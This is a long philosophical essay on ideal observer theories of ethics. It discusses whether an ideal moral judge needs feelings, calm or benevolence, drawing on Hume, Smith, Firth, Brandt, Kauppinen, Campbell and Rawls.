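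Broad argues that moral feelings are not perceptions of rightness and wrongness. We can see a man write a cheque and hand it over, but we can't see whether he is paying a debt or bribing an official. That depends on his intentions, which we can only think about. So our moral feelings about other people's acts can't be perceptions of something in those acts. Since our moral feelings about our own acts seem to be just the same, Broad finds it unreasonable to treat those as perceptions either.

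However, he also mentions a difference between colours and morals that is less favourable to Firth's view. When someone says that an act is wrong, it always makes sense to ask what makes it wrong. The answer might be that it broke a promise, and it seems self-evident that breaking a promise at least tends to make an act wrong. It is not self-evident that gold looks yellow to us. If breaking promises is wrong only because an observer would react to it in a certain way, its wrongness seems to depend on a fact about psychology that could have been different.

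### Koons's case against feelings and desires

Koons develops this worry into a general objection. He uses "affective" to cover desires and feelings of obligation as well as emotions, so his arguments apply to nearly every response except belief. He targets theories on which an act is wrong *because* it would cause some affective response in ideal conditions. He mostly leaves aside theories on which wrong acts *merit* the response, since "merit" is already a normative word.

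His argument about emotions goes like this:

1. If an emotion determines which acts are wrong, then there is some emotion that wrong acts, and only wrong acts, would cause in ideal conditions.
2. Several different emotions can be appropriate responses to the same wrong act.
3. Each of those emotions can also be an appropriate response to something that isn't morally wrong.
4. So no emotion determines which acts are wrong.

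To support the second premise, Koons describes a Tibetan monk who survived when Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in his monastery. The monk was deeply sad about the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people might be angry or bitter, and none of them would be making a mistake. To support the third, he points out that anger can be the right response to incompetence. So we can't define a wrong act as one that causes anger, disgust, or bitterness, since incompetence would fit that definition too.

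Sentimentalists, who think that morality depends on feelings, have a good reply. Koons says that people's emotions vary with their temperament, their mood and their relationship to the victim and the culprit. Ideal observers have no special relationship to either, so their emotions should vary less. Sentimentalists also don't have to identify the moral feeling by an everyday name like "anger". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume identifies it by its cause. For him, moral approval is a pleasure we get from considering a person's character in general, without regard to our own interests. The entry also says that the Earl of Shaftesbury, an earlier sentimentalist, thought that moral evaluation is mainly about the motive behind an act. A theorist could combine the two views and count as disapproval any unfavourable feeling that a person's motives would cause in a disinterested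 observer. Both the monk's sadness and other people's anger could then qualify, but irritation with a clumsy plumber would not.

The theorist has only said which feelings count as approval, and this doesn't settle which motives will cause them, just as a rule about who may vote doesn't settle who wins the election. This answers an objection Koons might raise, that the motives alone now determine what the observer approves of.

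Koons's other argument covers desires as well:

1. On the theories he is attacking, the affective response makes an act right or wrong.
2. Affective responses are only contingently rational. There could be creatures who had them for no reason, and human beings often have irrational ones.
3. A response of that kind can explain why people act as they do, and it can be evidence that an act is right, but it can't make the act right.
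4. We take morality to be objective, so that if one person says an act is right and another says it isn't, at most one of them is correct. Affective responses vary too much to guarantee this.
5. Morality doesn't need affective responses to determine what is true. We can account for its content and its authority in other ways.
6. So we should reject these theories.

He draws on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard for the third premise. People might have moral instincts so strong that they were miserable whenever they disobeyed them. They might still decide that these instincts had no legitimate claim on them, and get rid of the instincts if they could.

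One possible reply is that ideal conditions would remove the irrational responses. A man terrified of a harmless snake, for example, may not know that it is harmless. Koons answers that people would bring their moral commitments into ideal conditions. Someone committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating animals after learning all the facts, while someone else might accept killing them painlessly for food. The theorist can't require observers to have the correct commitments, because that would be circular. Koons also thinks that people with no commitments at all would react too crudely to settle many moral questions. He calls the idea that we have dispositions untouched by upbringing and moral belief "the myth of the innocent disposition".

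This is a serious problem for Firth, who needs all ideal observers to agree, but Koons may not avoid it himself. He thinks that morality could not arise or survive without benevolence, but that benevolent creatures could work out norms against cruelty by considering how to protect one another's well-being or autonomy. Benevolence would then explain why they had a morality without making any particular moral claim true. A sentimentalist can ask why well-being should settle moral questions when, say, obedience to one's ancestors does not. If Koons answers that people care about well-being, then a feeling still helps determine what is right, though at an earlier stage, so he needs to give a different reason.

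The sentimentalist can answer the claim that feelings are the wrong sort of thing to make acts right, but the claim that feelings vary is harder to answer. The most defensible reply is probably to accept a more limited objectivity than Firth wanted, on which moral claims are true or false in the same way for everyone whose feelings are similar enough, though perhaps not for every possible rational creature.

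### Approving and sorting

A theorist could say that approval involves no feeling at all, but she would then have to explain what makes a reaction approval. Imagine an observer who learns everything about each act and assigns it to class A or class B. The observer is perfectly consistent and impartial, and doesn't care how many acts of either kind people perform. Even if every act in class A relieves suffering and every act in class B causes it, there is no reason to say that the observer approves of the acts in class A, because it is possible to sort things into classes without favouring either class.

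The theorist might say that class A contains the acts the observer considers right, but then the reaction is a moral belief again and the definition is circular. Or she might say that the observer would prefer that people perform the acts in class A, and would make sure they did if it could. This answer is better, because preferring something is at least one way of being for it. It also fits Kawall's term for the observer's reaction, "pro-attitude", which covers desires as well as warm feelings.

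But treating approval as a desire does little to solve the puzzle. Hume counted desire and aversion among the passions, so the observer still has passions in his sense. It may have no emotions in the modern sense, but it must still care which acts people perform, and the theorist has to explain where that preference comes from.

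## Calm feeling and strong feeling

People can want something for years while feeling very little about it. Mary wants her savings to be safe, but she notices the desire only when the bank sends her an alarming letter. Hume calls such desires calm passions in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). An ideal observer whose passions were all calm could care which acts people perform and still seem to have no passions.

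Hume thinks that people often mistake calm passions for reason. Reasoning rarely stirs any emotion, so they attribute to reason anything in the mind that works as quietly. Suppose Steve is furious with his sister and types a cruel message, but doesn't send it. He may say that reason stopped him. On Hume's view, Steve can reason that the message would end their friendship, but this will stop him only if he cares about the friendship. Only an impulse can hold back another impulse, and reasoning alone doesn't produce one. So another passion must have stopped him, one calm enough for him to mistake it for reason.

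### Calm is not the same as weak

It is tempting to think that a calm passion must be a weak one. Hume, in *Of the causes of the violent passions*, keeps the two ideas apart. A passion is violent if it causes disorder in the mind, and strong if it has a large influence on what the person does. All four combinations are possible:

| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm** | A mild wish that the neighbours would paint their fence | A father's settled concern for his children |
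| **Violent** | Stage fright that never stops a singer from going on | A rage in which a man hits his brother |

A calm passion can outweigh a violent one because agitation is often a sign of resistance. When someone gives up smoking, the wish to stay off cigarettes may cause turmoil for weeks because it conflicts with the craving. Ten years later she walks past the tobacconist without a thought. The wish now governs her conduct completely, and she hardly feels it. Hume says that a passion that has become "a settled principle of action" no longer produces noticeable agitation, because habit and its own force have made everything else yield to it. He calls it "strength of mind" when someone's calm passions prevail over the violent ones, though he adds that nobody is like this all the time.

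According to *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul*, Hume calls a passion calm when it does not disrupt a person's natural or customary ways of thinking, even if the person feels it. A calm observer could therefore feel a good deal, as long as its feelings did not disrupt its thinking.

It is less clear that moral approval is calm. Hume classes the sense of "beauty and deformity in action" as calm, and love and hatred as violent, though he admits that the division is "far from being exact". Cohon (2019) reports in *Moral Sentiments in Hume and Adam Smith* that some scholars think Hume's approval and disapproval simply are kinds of love and hatred, which would make them violent. Cohon takes no position on that, but she thinks they at least work in the same way, in that we assess a person without wanting anything from her. For example, Cohon admires the sprinter Florence Griffith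 Joyner but has no desires about her. If Cohon is right, Hume's approval differs from even a calm preference about how people act.

### Correcting for distance

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume raises an objection to his own theory that approval comes from sympathy. People sympathise more with their neighbours than with strangers on the other side of the world, yet an Englishman gives the same approval to the same good qualities in China as in England.

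Hume answers that people allow for their own position when they judge. Distant objects look small, and a beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than it does close up. Nobody concludes that the objects have shrunk or that the face has become less beautiful, because everyone knows how they would look from nearer. Hume thinks that people learn to correct their feelings about character in the same way. A diligent servant may inspire more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus, whom the master knows only from history books. The master still doesn't call the servant the better man, since he knows that he would admire Brutus much more if he were equally close to him.

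People have a practical reason to do this. If they praised and blamed only from their own positions, they would constantly contradict one another, and would contradict themselves whenever a stranger became a friend. So they fix on what Hume calls "steady and general points of view". When they judge someone's character, they set aside their own interests and sympathise with the people who deal with him.

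The people close to someone can be a poor guide to that person's character. In *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, Kauppinen (2013) objects that Silvio Berlusconi's cronies no doubt favour him, so if we shared their pleasures, we would think the former Italian prime minister an excellent fellow. Kauppinen thinks a judge must also consider the motives behind a person's actions.

Hume admits that people learn to correct their feelings, "or at least" their language when the feelings are too stubborn. The master calls Brutus the better man but still feels fonder of the servant. His correction is then mainly a belief about how he would feel in another position. Hume gives the same account of blame. We blame a bad action in a history book as much as one in our own neighbourhood, which means that we know the historical action would excite equally strong disapproval if it were as close.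 This is close to modern ideal observer theory, which also appeals to what somebody would feel in specified conditions.

Suppose Mary reads about a medieval massacre over breakfast and calmly judges that it was atrocious. On Hume's account, she is relying on how horrified she would have been if it had happened nearby, so the strong feeling sets the standard. Using her mild feeling instead would be like deciding that a ship on the horizon is small because it looks small. Correcting for our point of view can also weaken a feeling, as when we make allowances for a rival who opposes us because his own interests are at stake. Correction therefore makes feelings more stable, but not always calmer.

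### Smith and the scratched knee

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith describes a spectator whose feelings are usually cooler than those of the person he is watching. The spectator can't feel another man's pain directly, so he imagines himself in the man's situation. He then feels something similar but "weaker in degree", and the feeling is stronger the more vividly he imagines the situation.

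The spectator's feeling depends more on the sufferer's situation than on the emotion the sufferer displays. Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, illustrates this with a man who falls, scratches his knee slightly and gets extremely upset. A spectator can understand how upset the man is, but he feels hardly anything when he imagines having such a scratch himself, so he doesn't sympathise with the man's agitation. For Smith, approval depends on whether the two people's feelings match, so the spectator disapproves of the man's reaction.

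The man with the scratched knee wants sympathy, which gives him a reason to calm down. Smith says a sufferer can hope for sympathy only by "lowering his passion to that pitch" at which spectators can go along with him. With practice, he may come to see his misfortunes more as other people do.

Smith's spectator sometimes favours stronger feeling over calm. Smith places the right pitch of feeling at "a certain mediocrity", meaning a middle level, and a feeling can fall below it. Suppose Anna's business partner steals her savings and she merely shrugs. Even a cool spectator who imagines being robbed by his own partner feels more resentment than Anna does, so he can disapprove of her for feeling too little. Smith thinks grief and resentment are more often too high than too low, but when they are too low, people call it insensibility or "want of spirit".

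Smith's account would change if his spectator had the imagination of Firth's observer. An ordinary spectator imagines the pain of a broken leg only faintly, so he sympathises more easily with the injured man if the man restrains his groans. An observer who imagined the pain with full vividness might feel almost what the man feels, and would not need him to restrain himself.

The scratched knee is a harder case, because "imagining what the man goes through" could mean two things. Kauppinen distinguishes imagining *oneself* in another person's situation from imagining being *that person* in it, with his beliefs and character. An observer that did the first would feel the scratch and think little of it, while an observer that did the second would also feel the man's agitation. Firth's omnipercipient observer must know what the agitation is like, but Harman's spectator shows that an observer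 can know this without approving of the agitation.

### Who asks for a calm judge?

Richard Brandt is the modern ideal observer theorist who explicitly mentions calm. In *Ethical Theory* (1959), he gives a sample definition on which x is better than y if anyone who was fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, "in a calm frame of mind" and otherwise normal would prefer x to y.

Firth's six traits do not include calm. The closest is dispassion. On the narrow reading, dispassion limits what the observer's emotions are about but not how turbulent they are. On the wide reading, the observer has no emotions, so requiring calm as well would be pointless. Brandt's judge can have emotions, and so can be more or less agitated by them.

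Firth could have added calm by the method he used for the other traits, since people do object to a juror who is too upset to think. But they object largely because an upset juror may overlook or forget evidence, which an omniscient observer can't do. Omniscience wouldn't prevent agitation that distorts a person's reaction without hiding any facts. A man may, for example, know for certain that a spider is harmless and still be unable to stay in the room with it.

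### The case against calm

One objection is that some wrongs can be seen properly only with outrage. This might mean that anger makes people notice things. A clerk might process eviction papers for years without thinking about the families, until one case makes her angry and she starts to read the files. That is a good reason for ordinary people not to be too calm, but the ideal observer already knows all the facts and doesn't need anger to notice them.

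The objection might instead be that a calm reaction to a massacre is inadequate even in someone who knows all about it. Hume has some sympathy with this. He thinks a lack of anger can be a sign of weakness, and that when we see cruelty, our pity for the victims turns into a stronger hatred of the culprit than we feel on any other occasion. Also, if the observer's reactions determine how wrong acts are, and it reacts to everything with the same mild disapproval, then murder is no worse than pushing into a queue.

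Hume's distinction between calm and weak passions answers the theoretical worry. The observer might be calm about both acts and still be willing to give up almost anything to prevent the murder, but very little to protect the queue. A theorist can measure how wrong an act is by how strongly the observer opposes it, whether or not the opposition is violent. Someone who thinks the observer ought to be shaken by a massacre will not be satisfied, but needs to explain what being shaken would add to the observer's verdict.

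More troublingly, calm may be an effect of distance. Hume says that the same good causes a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote. Elsewhere he imagines somebody on the shore watching a ship in a storm. If the ship is far away, the watcher sees less of what is happening and is calmer, and he may even take some pleasure in being safe on land. But if it comes so close that he can see the sailors' faces and hear their cries, Hume thinks that nobody could be savage enough to enjoy the sight or resist feeling compassion.

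Brandt's definition guards against this by requiring a vivid imagination, which in effect brings the ship close to the shore. But Hume's principle then implies that the judge's passions will become violent, so one person may struggle to be both vividly imaginative and calm, as Brandt requires. Omniscience helps a little, because Hume thinks that uncertainty inflames the passions, and an omniscient observer is never uncertain. People who see suffering every day can also learn to stay calm. A surgeon may operate with a steady hand and care a great deal about the patient, but she probably doesn't vividly imagine his pain while she cuts.

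Calm can also come from comfort. In one of Kauppinen's examples, a beggar politely asks a rich man for a coin, and the rich man brushes past him. A bystander who sympathises with the beggar resents the rich man. Later, the bystander meets the rich man at a casino and hears that he has worked hard for his money and believes charity discourages self-reliance. The bystander feels torn. He could recover his calm by concentrating on his cocktail and accepting the rich man's excuses, but he would be calm because he had stopped thinking about the beggar.

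Two critics of Firth object to the requirement of dispassion itself. One of them, Jonathan Harrison, objected in 1956 that sympathy stirs up passion in Smith's spectator. This is a good objection to a judge with no emotions, but someone who asks only for a calm judge can accept it, because the spectator's passion may be fairly quiet. It is unclear whether Harrison's own theory dropped the requirement, since Campbell's account of him conflicts with Rankin's. Both could be right if Harrison rejected Firth's version and kept a weaker one, but that is only a guess.

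Rankin argues that a passionate judge would supply a motive for action and keep ethics within human grasp. But calm passions move people too, so supplying a motive doesn't require violent ones. It also isn't obvious whose motive she needs to explain. The ideal observer never has to act, and although Steve does, an imaginary being's anger gives him no motive unless he already shares some of it or cares what such a being would feel.

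Her point about what humans can grasp is stronger. Steve can use his own feelings to guess how a passionate judge would react, but not how a judge without feelings would. Kawall's comparison with zoologists and bats doesn't help much, because zoologists can observe bats, but we have no ideal observer to study. Still, a judge with strong, calm concerns might be familiar enough for Steve to understand, so the argument supports giving the observer feelings more than making those feelings turbulent.

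### Turning feelings up and down

Kauppinen defends Hume and Smith's idea that people should correct their sympathies without getting rid of them. He focuses mainly on empathy with resentment and gratitude, rather than with pleasure and pain, because resentment responds to the disrespect in an act as well as to the harm. For example, a bystander outside a casino shares a beggar's resentment and also feels sorry that the beggar has no coffee.

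Natural empathy is biased towards people who are close or similar to us. Kauppinen proposes that we regulate it in two steps, by reference to an ideal perspective such as that of an impartial spectator. We first attend to how an act looks to each person it affects, which tends to increase our empathy with strangers and opponents. We then reconsider what the act means, using only expectations that anyone could share, which tends to reduce our empathy with friends and people like ourselves. The bystander has to think about the beggar again, but also ask whether the beggar's resentment is one that anybody could go along with.

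Kauppinen compares a renegade soldier who shoots an Afghan family at close range to relieve his frustration with a renegade drone operator in Miami who kills another Afghan family with a missile for the same reason. The philosopher Michael Slote, who bases morality on natural empathy, holds that we have a stronger obligation not to kill face to face, because doing so shows a greater lack of empathy. Kauppinen thinks this is close to absurd. If we imagine being one of the victims, or someone who loves them, he expects us to be just as angry with the drone operator. Regulation here stops distance from weakening our anger, much as Hume's correction does when we read about a massacre in a history book.

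Jesse Prinz, a critic of empathy, objects that people rarely take up such a point of view, and that nobody can empathise with every person in need. Kauppinen replies that people don't have to, because they can form principles by regulating their empathy in simple cases and then apply those principles to large ones. The objection hardly applies to an ideal observer, who can imagine everyone's experience at once.

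Another attraction is that the reason for regulating empathy isn't a moral one. People who express only their raw sympathies get into endless quarrels, and they can avoid many of them by reacting in ways that others could share. A theorist could use this to explain why some feelings count and others don't without first assuming that some are morally better. But the pressure to avoid quarrels comes from people we have to get along with, and Kauppinen says it is strongest for judgements about members of one's own group. A group that never has to deal with outsiders, or can safely ignore their complaints, has much less reason to correct its feelings about them. Kauppinen also mainly aims to explain why people make the moral judgements they do, and that explanation could be correct even if ideal observer theory is wrong about what makes acts right.

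### A calm judge and a calm reaction

Kauppinen's regulated empathy can end in resentment or anger, because a judge who is calm when she takes up a case may not react to it calmly. Brandt's clause describes the judge and does not limit how strongly she may prefer one thing to another.

A good reason to want the judge to start out calm is that an emotion already present can strengthen a new one. Suppose Anna's boss shouts at her all afternoon, and she comes home to find that her son has broken a vase. She is furious with him, though on another day she would have been mildly annoyed. Hume's explanation is that when two emotions are present together, the stronger one easily absorbs the weaker and gains force from it. Anna's anger with her boss has turned into anger with her son. Hume says this is also why politicians with news to announce first make their audience curious, so that the suspense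 will add to whatever passion they want to arouse.

The theorist can exclude such cases by requiring that the judge's reaction get none of its force from feelings aroused by anything other than the case being judged. This condition contains no moral words. It excludes Anna's fury about the vase but would allow her outrage at a massacre she read about on a quiet morning.

Brandt's wording leaves open whether the judge must also *remain* calm. Once the massacre has outraged Anna, she is no longer calm, so her preferences at that moment may not count. The stricter requirement has some merit, because an observer overwhelmed by what it has just imagined might want a harsher punishment than it would want an hour later, and a theory that defines rightness by the observer's reaction must specify which reaction counts. Requiring calm throughout is one way to do this. Another is to follow Hume and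 use the feeling the observer would have from a fixed position, however strong it is. This seems better, because it keeps the observer's reactions stable without assuming that the mildest one is the most accurate.

On either version, calm does not determine what the observer cares about. Hume's examples of calm instincts include resentment as well as benevolence. A man can wish everybody ill as calmly as Mary wants her savings to be safe, and he could consider the massacre calmly and prefer that it go ahead.

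## Why an impartial observer would care about anything

People usually want an impartial judge not to care which side wins. An ideal observer is impartial in every dispute, so perhaps it would not care about anything. Harman thinks every ideal observer theory has to explain why an impartial spectator cares what an agent does. In his view twentieth-century writers tended to ignore such "psychological" questions, so he looks for answers in Hutcheson, Hume and Smith.

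### Why "because it is right" is no answer

The natural answer is that the observer cares because some acts are right and others are wrong. Likewise, if someone asks Mary why she opposes evicting a sick tenant, she can say that it would be wrong.

An ideal observer theorist can't say the same about the observer. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, as Harman presents it, Socrates asks whether the gods love good acts because the acts are good, or whether the acts are good because the gods love them. If both were true, the gods would love an act for its goodness, but its goodness would just be their love for it. They would then love the act for being loved by them, which Harman calls perverse.

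According to ideal observer theory, acts are right because the observer would approve of them, so the observer must approve for some reason other than their rightness. If Steve jumps into a pond to save a child, the observer can approve because the child will live, or because Steve was brave, but not because the rescue was right.

Many people feel that ideal observer theory gets things backwards. In *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty*, Kawall (2004) considers the objection that virtuous observers react against torturing puppies because the suffering is already bad, so they only detect its badness. He answers with an idea from Hallvard Lillehammer that ordinary differences between options can explain why a fully informed person favours one of them. For example, someone may favour a joke because of the pleasure it gives. In the same way, the puppies' pain can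 explain the observer's disapproval even if the pain was not already bad. This is a good reply, but it works only for an observer who minds pain, because one who didn't would know about the same pain and have no reason to disapprove.

A similar difficulty arises for divine command theory, which holds that people's obligations come from God's commands. If God could command anything, he could make cruelty obligatory. Bass, in *Divine Command Theory without a Divine Commander*, explains how recent defenders of the theory avoid this result. Robert Adams, for example, identifies wrongness with being contrary to the commands of a *loving* God. A God described only as powerful and knowing could be the being Bass calls Clod, an all-knowing creator who is cruel, malicious or arbitrary. Bass argues that a suitably described ideal observer could play the same role in ethics as Adams's God. The description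 would then have to exclude an observer with Clod's character.

Adams can also say that God is good, because his theory explains only obligation and leaves goodness to another theory. Firth meant his formula to cover ethical terms in general, so he would have to describe a kinder observer without calling it good.

### Three sources of concern

Hutcheson thought God had made people benevolent, so that they naturally like other people's happiness and dislike their misery. As spectators, they therefore favour acts that make people happy, without needing to think of those acts as right. Campbell regards Hutcheson as the originator of the benevolent ideal observer theory, because Hutcheson says we are morally obliged to do something when every spectator who fully considered the circumstances would approve of our doing it and disapprove of our not doing it.

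Hutcheson's theory leads to utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. He wrote that the best action "procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers".

Harman objects that benevolence is too weak to motivate people to act morally. Most people's wish to make strangers happier is much weaker than their aversion to killing, stealing or breaking a promise. This objection damages Hutcheson's account of agents much more than his account of spectators. Someone who finds a wallet full of cash needs a strong motive to return it, because he would like to keep it. A spectator has nothing to gain from the wallet, so even a mild preference for other people's happiness can determine what he approves of.

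Hume thinks that people keep their promises largely out of self-interest, since nobody will deal with them otherwise, and that spectators approve of promise-keeping out of benevolence. Hutcheson had simply assumed this benevolence, but Hume explains it. On Harman's reading of Hume, to think of someone as being in pain is to have a painful feeling oneself, located in one's image of that person. Thinking that other people are unhappy is therefore unpleasant, so spectators prefer acts that make others happier.

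Hume's spectator also thinks about the usual effects of similar acts, because the mind passes from one idea to others associated with it. Harman concludes that Hume's theory tends towards rule utilitarianism, which judges an act by what acts of that sort generally do. Ben-Moshe, in *Hume's General Point of View*, describes something similar in Hume's treatment of "virtue in rags". We admire a generous man even if bad luck prevents him from helping anyone, because we imagine the good such a character usually does.

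Smith's spectator imagines himself in the agent's situation and approves when the agent's feeling matches the one he imagines having. He doesn't add up pleasures and pains, so his verdicts need not be utilitarian.

Suppose a poor man steals a coat from a rich man who owns twenty. Hutcheson's spectator approves if this theft produces more happiness than any alternative. Hume's spectator thinks of what thefts usually do, such as making people afraid for their belongings, and so probably disapproves. But he might instead think of what usually happens when cold people get warm clothes. Harman points out that for Hume, which acts count as similar depends on the associations in the spectator's mind. Smith's spectator imagines being the owner and shares his resentment. He also imagines being the thief, but cannot sympathize with a man who puts himself so far ahead of someone else. Smith says that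 a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if he would gain much more than the rich man would lose.

Smith's spectator doesn't have to be benevolent to begin with. Campbell explains that when the spectator imagines receiving someone's kindness, he can't help being pleased, so he comes to approve of kindness. Ben-Moshe argues that knowledge, impartiality and sympathy should be enough to prevent such a spectator from being cruel or misanthropic. He adds that, according to Smith, people enjoy being able to sympathise with others and are hurt when they can't, even if the shared feeling would be painful.

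This gives Smith a partial defence against the sadist. A man who enjoys other people's pain still dislikes his own, so he will feel some resentment when he imagines being the victim. But he will also share the torturer's enjoyment when he imagines being the torturer. Smith's method makes the sadist consider both situations, but he still responds to them with his own feelings.

### Firth's reason for leaving out compassion

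According to Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, Firth held that the ideal observer has general interests but no particular ones, and that without general interests it would have no significant moral reactions. A wish that people keep their promises would be a general interest. However, Rawls notes that Firth does not specify what these interests are, so nobody can use them to work out what the observer would approve of.

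Relieving suffering is an obvious thing for an impartial observer to care about, and love or compassion would give the observer that concern. In the passage Campbell quotes, Firth grants that these virtues may make someone a better person, but he leaves them out of his ideal observer because he thinks their value to a judge lies in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them.

For many ordinary judges, compassion plausibly matters only because it helps them notice relevant facts and be fair. Suppose a hospital asks a nurse whether a doctor neglected a patient. Her compassion led her to notice how long the patient was in pain, and to pay attention to him even though he was a stranger. If a colleague without her compassion had noticed the same things and was equally fair, the hospital might trust the colleague's report just as much.

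But the nurse and her colleague can apply the hospital's rules about how quickly doctors must respond to pain, and no one has to care about the patient to find out whether a doctor broke them. An ideal observer has no such rules, because its own reaction determines whether the neglect was wrong. So compassion may be necessary for having a reaction that could serve as a standard, even if it isn't necessary for applying one.

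We can test Firth's claim by imagining three observers who know everything about the patient's pain and picture it as vividly as possible. None of them has a special interest in the patient or the doctor. The first feels sorry for the patient and disapproves of the neglect, the second is unmoved and doesn't disapprove, and the third enjoys the patient's pain and hopes the doctor stays away. They have the same knowledge and are equally disinterested, so neither quality can explain why they react differently.

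Firth might deny that all three are possible. If Hume is right that thinking of someone's pain involves having a painful feeling, then nobody could imagine the patient's pain vividly and be completely unmoved. Omnipercipience would then involve some sort of sympathy, so Firth would not need to add compassion.

Even so, an observer could be pained by the patient's suffering without caring about him. A visitor who finds the ward distressing may just go home. An omniscient observer can't escape by leaving, but it might be as satisfied if the patient died as if he recovered, since either would end the pain. Smith's man with the scratched knee raises another difficulty, because a spectator can fully understand his agitation without sharing it. The observer who enjoys the patient's pain may enjoy it because he knows how bad it feels.

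### Adding benevolence

Campbell thinks the theorist should say what the observer cares about. He distinguishes caring about something for its own sake, which he calls a final care, from caring about it for the sake of something else. A racing driver, for example, cares about speed because he cares about winning. If he didn't care about winning or anything else for its own sake, he would have no reason to care about speed. An observer with no final cares would therefore have no cares at all. And if the theorist lets the observer's "otherwise normal" psychology supply its final cares, the observer may have the final cares of a sadist.

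Campbell's observer therefore cares about only one thing for its own sake, the welfare of conscious creatures, and cares about it impartially. Other philosophers had assumed something like this without arguing for it. R. M. Hare even cited Firth when he described the ideal observer as equally benevolent to everyone.

Two arguments that Campbell cites suggest why the observer should care about welfare in particular. Christian Coons points out that typical wrongs such as killing, theft and deception all tend to be bad for their victims, and that they usually seem more serious the worse they are for the victims. L. W. Sumner argues that if only one thing matters for its own sake, welfare is the only plausible choice, because loyalty or courage would be too narrow to cover every case. But Campbell doubts that anyone could give a fully satisfactory argument. If somebody insisted that it is bad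 for people's lives to go well, he would conclude that this person was talking about something other than morality.

Adding benevolence also answers Lewis's worry that seasickness would have been a value if people had been disposed to value it. Campbell illustrates this kind of contingency with a theory on which things are cool because young people in Brooklyn say so. On this theory, portable record players are cool, but they would not have been if those young people's tastes had been different. An observer that did not care about welfare would not be benevolent, so welfare is valuable in every possible world, even though its value depends on the benevolent observer's reaction.

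This necessity is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from how the observer is defined. A malevolent observer defined in the same way would favour misery in every possible world. The theorist still has to explain why value depends on the benevolent observer's reactions rather than the malevolent one's.

Harrison's charge of "rigging the election" is more serious here than it was for consistency and dispassion. Campbell takes it to cover any substantive character trait, including benevolence. If a theorist already believes that relieving pain is right, and so defines the observer as wanting pain relieved, it is no surprise that the observer approves of relieving it.

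Campbell again replies that moral beliefs can guide the choice of a definition without making the definition circular. His theory would fail if things had value independently of the observer, but using moral beliefs this way doesn't imply that things have such value. Without this guidance, a theorist might as well choose an observer who cared only about the number of blades of grass in Mongolia, which has nothing to do with morality. He adds that philosophers who believe in moral facts independent of anyone's reactions use the same method, since they consult their feelings about particular killings when deciding whether killing is wrong in general.

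This reply shows that the definition isn't circular, but the observer then can't independently support the beliefs used to define it. Suppose Anna promised her dying father to visit his brother's grave every year. She thinks she ought to keep her promise even if breaking it would affect nobody's welfare. Campbell's observer wouldn't object to her breaking it in that case. Anna could respond by proposing an observer who cares about promises as well as welfare. Campbell would then have to argue that promises don't matter for their own sake, which is the very point they disagree about.

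People who disagree about cases can often agree about what a judge should be like, but this doesn't help much. Anna and Campbell would probably agree that a judge should be unbiased but disagree about whether a good judge cares about promises for their own sake.

Kawall's virtuous observer may do better. It requires an independent account of the virtues, and he mentions that they might be the traits people need to flourish. Anna and Campbell could then investigate something other than their own moral beliefs. But the observer's reactions would then explain only what makes acts right, and some other theory would have to explain what makes a trait a virtue.

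### Does a sympathetic observer merge people together?

A benevolent observer who considers a conflict between Steve and Anna cares about both, so its benevolence doesn't immediately determine what it approves of. Rawls describes a perfectly sympathetic spectator who decides by imagining himself in each person's place in turn and feeling what each of them feels. The pains he imagines offset the pleasures, and the strength of his approval matches the net total.

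Rawls objects that this treats many people as if they were one. He says that utilitarianism "mistakes impersonality for impartiality". He quotes the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who says it is rational for him to put up with a painful visit to the dentist to prevent toothache. Smart asks why it isn't equally rational to choose a similar pain for Jones, if that is the only way to spare Robinson a toothache. An obvious difference is that Smart benefits from his own visit to the dentist, whereas Jones would suffer only for Robinson's benefit. A spectator who feels both pains as his own can easily miss this difference.

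Rawls proposes to define impartiality without sympathy. An impartial judgement, for him, is one that follows the principles people would choose in the original position, where they pursue their own interests but don't know their own talents or place in society. Nobody there can favour himself, because nobody knows which principles would benefit him.

Campbell accepts a form of utilitarianism and one of its least popular implications, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "Repugnant Conclusion". According to this conclusion, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a much smaller one whose lives are excellent. An observer who adds up everyone's welfare would prefer the larger population.

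An observer can care about people without adding up their welfare. Disinterest and dispassion prevent it from favouring Jones because he is Jones, but it can still object whenever anybody has to suffer for someone else's benefit, since that objection doesn't single out a particular person. Ben-Moshe argues that Smith's spectator keeps people separate in a similar way, comparing each person's interests as they appear from that person's own perspective without combining them into a single set of desires. Rawls himself grants that an ideal observer might approve of exactly the social systems that satisfy his principles of justice, as long as the theorist makes no specific assumptions about the observer's psychology.

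Rawls points out that calling the observer benevolent doesn't settle what the observer would choose when people's claims conflict. Benevolence is then, he says, "at sea". A father who loves both his children wants each of them to do well, but his love doesn't tell him which one to send to university when he can pay for only one. To find out what benevolence would recommend, Rawls borrows an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and imagines a person who knows that he is about to split into all the members of a society. Each of the resulting people will live a separate life, so a large gain for one will not make up for another's misery. Rawls admits that it is unclear what this person would choose, but he thinks that principles protecting each individual are now a more plausible choice than maximizing total satisfaction.

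### Why should its reactions bind us?

If Firth's observer is as detached from human sensibilities as Ben-Moshe thinks, its decisions may not matter to us. Suppose Steve learned that the observer disapproved of his job. He might find this interesting and carry on as before.

Harman objected that spectator theories make morality too "outer directed", as if good people were trying to please an audience. Kawall uses two imaginary women to answer a similar objection from the philosopher Nick Zangwill. Alicia wants saints such as the Buddha and Albert Schweitzer to approve of what she does, because she thinks their approval makes an act right. Brandi wants them to think she's cool. Only Brandi seems shallow, so seeking approval need not be wrong if it is the right kind of approval from the right kind of person.

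However, Alicia admires the saints for what they care about as well as for what they know. Firth's observer is harder to admire in this way, because Firth doesn't say what its general interests are. If they concerned only the grass in Mongolia, its reactions would have no authority over Steve, however much it knew.

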